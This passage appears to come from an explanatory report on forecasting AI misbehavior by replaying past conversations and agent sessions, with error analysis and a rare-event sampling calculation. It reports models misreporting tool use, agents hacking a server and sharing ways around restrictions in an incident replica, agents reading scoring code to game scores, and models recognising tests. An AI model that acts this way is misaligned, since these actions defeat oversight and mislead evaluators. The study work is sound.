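| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
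| Misreporting what a tool did | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI's simulation predicted 17 cases per million replies, but the real rate was 352 per million, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled.

Most errors were much smaller. Across all 20 categories, the median error factor was about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. A developer could work with errors of that size when deciding whether a problem is common enough to delay a release. It would be much harder to rely on a method that is occasionally wrong by a factor of 21 if the developer can't tell which forecasts are that far off.

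The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for forecasting it. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

### Separating two sources of error

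A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. To separate these, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations after its release. This gave them three rates to compare:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations.
- S, from GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations in the simulation.
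- R, the real rate.

S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference beyond chance must come from the environment. F and S come from the same model and environment, so the difference between them must come from the sample of conversations. The two errors multiply:

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 redoing its own conversations gives 10, and the forecast was 8. The environment made the rate four times too low (10/40), and the old conversations lowered it by another factor of 1.25 (8/10), so the forecast is five times too low. If the old conversations had instead raised the forecast to 20, it would be off by only a factor of 2 because the two errors would partly cancel out, but the environment would be just as inaccurate.

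For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. Tools may also have contributed, because a model's reply can depend on what its browser returns, and the simulation has to reproduce that for an old conversation. It seems plausible that calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to this, because it is a way of using the browser.

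This method of splitting the error may be more useful than any of the forecasts. It works much like the objective tests of flight simulators. A laboratory can also do part of it before a release by having its current model redo its own conversations. If the simulated rates don't match the rates the laboratory has already measured, it has little reason to trust a forecast for the next model.

The sample of conversations still matters. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, which suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations available. But OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not be the only cause of the variation.

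### Recognition, and what outsiders can do

Real conversations contain few of the clues that make a test recognizable. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with about 99% to 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It often recognized the conventional tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it mislabeled, users were testing the model themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

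The model's reasoning followed the same pattern. Mentions of an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% of a set of tests for scheming. This is the best match between a test and deployment in the AI studies discussed so far, but it is also the easiest kind to achieve, because everything before the final reply in the simulated conversations is real.

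Few researchers outside a large developer have access to a million private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to settle a disagreement with a developer over one model's safety.

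### Simulated tools for a coding agent

An agent's next step often depends on files, websites and accounts that have changed since the original session. Researchers usually can't restore all of these, and letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

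They had a language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls, and gave it four kinds of help:

- The original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any failure that occurred at the time.
- A copy of the code as it was then, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands for real.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions.
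- Read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real beginning of a session with two endings and had to pick the real ending. The realism win rate was 11.6% with no help and 49.5% with all four kinds of help, about what guessing would give. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a careless judge alone doesn't explain the result.

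When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex sessions, the rates of misbehavior were also similar to the real ones. This is stronger evidence than the judge's verdicts, because endings can look right and still contain the wrong amount of misbehavior. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but they compared only the GPT-5.4 results with real data.

The original session is less useful when the new model does something the old one never tried. If GPT-5.4 ran the tests and stopped, its session doesn't show what would have happened if it had tried to disable them. The simulator then has to rely on the code, the database or its own guesses. The simulation is therefore likely to be least accurate when a new model misbehaves in a new way.

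### Reproducing the Hugging Face incident

Testers can also check whether a sandbox brings out behavior known to have occurred. The September 2026 study *OpenAI-HuggingFace* ran this check for the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Unlike UK AISI in its replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the researchers used public information to rebuild the circumstances in four separate environments where commands really ran.

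They tested nine models, including GLM 5.2, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with 64 runs at each step. Safeguards against hacking prevented them from using the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models consistently, and they had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the last two steps.

| Behavior in the real incident | Situation in the replica | What happened |
|---|---|---|
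| Leaving files on a shared server while trying to reach the internet | The task needs online data, but the agent has no internet access | GLM 5.2 tried to misuse the server in all 64 runs and left test files in 7 |
| Asking other agents for help | A file is missing, and other agents seem to have similar ones | Rare in all the models tested |
| Sharing ways around the restrictions | Other agents have left notes asking for internet access | Varied widely; GLM 5.3 often shared a method |
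| Using a shared method to reach an outside system | The answer to an impossible task is on a simulated Hugging Face server | Very common |

In the first environment, GLM 5.2 expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead both times. Yet it expressed concern about making up the missing data in 47 of the 64 runs. The model might have scored well on an honesty test without anyone learning that it would attack a server to avoid being dishonest.

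The second behavior became much more common when the researchers added a line saying the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents. They think the real agents may have had such training. Interest in other agents also seemed to matter in the third environment, where GLM 5.3 reasoned about them 92% of the time and GLM 5.2 only 2%.

The models often suspected that the task was artificial or a test. GLM 5.3 occasionally left notes warning other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. Some agents in the second environment found a flaw in the sandbox service and read the code that scored them. They inferred that asking for help would raise their score, so they asked. The researchers excluded these runs because the agents were misbehaving to score well.

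The study is good evidence that publicly available models will do most of what OpenAI's agents did. It is weaker evidence that the sandbox is realistic, because an environment that drove every agent to hack would pass the same check. The replicas offered fewer options than the real systems, which may have pushed agents toward the ones that remained. A fuller check would also replicate real jobs in which agents met similar obstacles and behaved well. If agents misbehaved in those replicas, the replicas would be producing more misbehavior than the real systems do.

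Each environment also started from a prepared situation with simulated colleagues, so the study doesn't measure how likely the whole sequence was. A low rate at one step may not offer much protection when there are many agents. If each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of asking for help, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent agents asks is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Building the environments took a lot of work, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. They then gave an auditor model only general descriptions of the four behaviors, and it eventually produced all of them in scenarios it devised itself. One of the behaviors, asking for help, took by far the most attempts. When another model reviewed each batch of attempts and suggested ideas for the next, the computing needed for an 80% chance of success fell by a factor of 2.2. This makes it easier to find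 a behavior that someone has described, but most of these behaviors weren't in standard tests because nobody had thought to describe them.

### Rare and unprecedented misbehavior

Deployment simulation needs past conversations and a reproduction needs a past incident, so neither provides much evidence about an action that no agent has yet taken in deployment, such as secretly sabotaging its successor's safety tests. There is no real rate to compare with a forecast and no record to use in rebuilding the circumstances.

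Even if the right situations are available, ruling out a rare event takes many runs. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent run. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough runs that a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time if p were that high:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

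A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, which gives 30,000. The table shows the exact numbers for several rates.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no misbehavior |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

To support a limit of 1 case of misbehavior in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. They need about 47,400 runs if one case occurs, or about 60,000 clean runs if the grader catches only half of all cases. A true rate just under the limit would still produce almost 100 cases in a million jobs.

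The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of deployment. Running 10 scenarios 3,000 times each gives 30,000 runs, but they support conclusions only about those 10 scenarios. If the agent recognizes the sandbox and behaves well for that reason, more runs will make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in deployment.

Generating 30,000 single replies takes little computer time, and OpenAI's study used far more. If an agent needs a week for each run of a long task, 30,000 runs would take almost 600 years of computer time, though a laboratory could run many at once. Deployment simulation avoids these long runs by regenerating only the next reply, and in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts for chat. But an agent could work slowly toward something harmful over hundreds of steps, and no single reply may look wrong.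 The old model's sessions also might not contain the situations that the new model would create through its own actions.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and then correcting for how rare those situations are. For example, suppose agents have access to a secret in 1 in 1,000 jobs, and all the misuse occurs in those jobs. Testers could then rule out a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 across all jobs by ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 among the jobs with a secret, which takes only 29 runs without misuse.

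The saving depends on knowing which jobs are dangerous. If an agent also misbehaves in ordinary jobs that nobody marked as dangerous, those 29 runs won't reveal it. Williams and colleagues add that even this kind of sampling would fail if a new model had abilities or tools that old conversations don't use. The F-35's testers faced a similar limit with battles that no range could stage, but they could check the radar, the missiles and the aircraft separately against measurements. Nobody has yet identified parts of an agent's decision to sabotage its developer that testers could measure in the same way.
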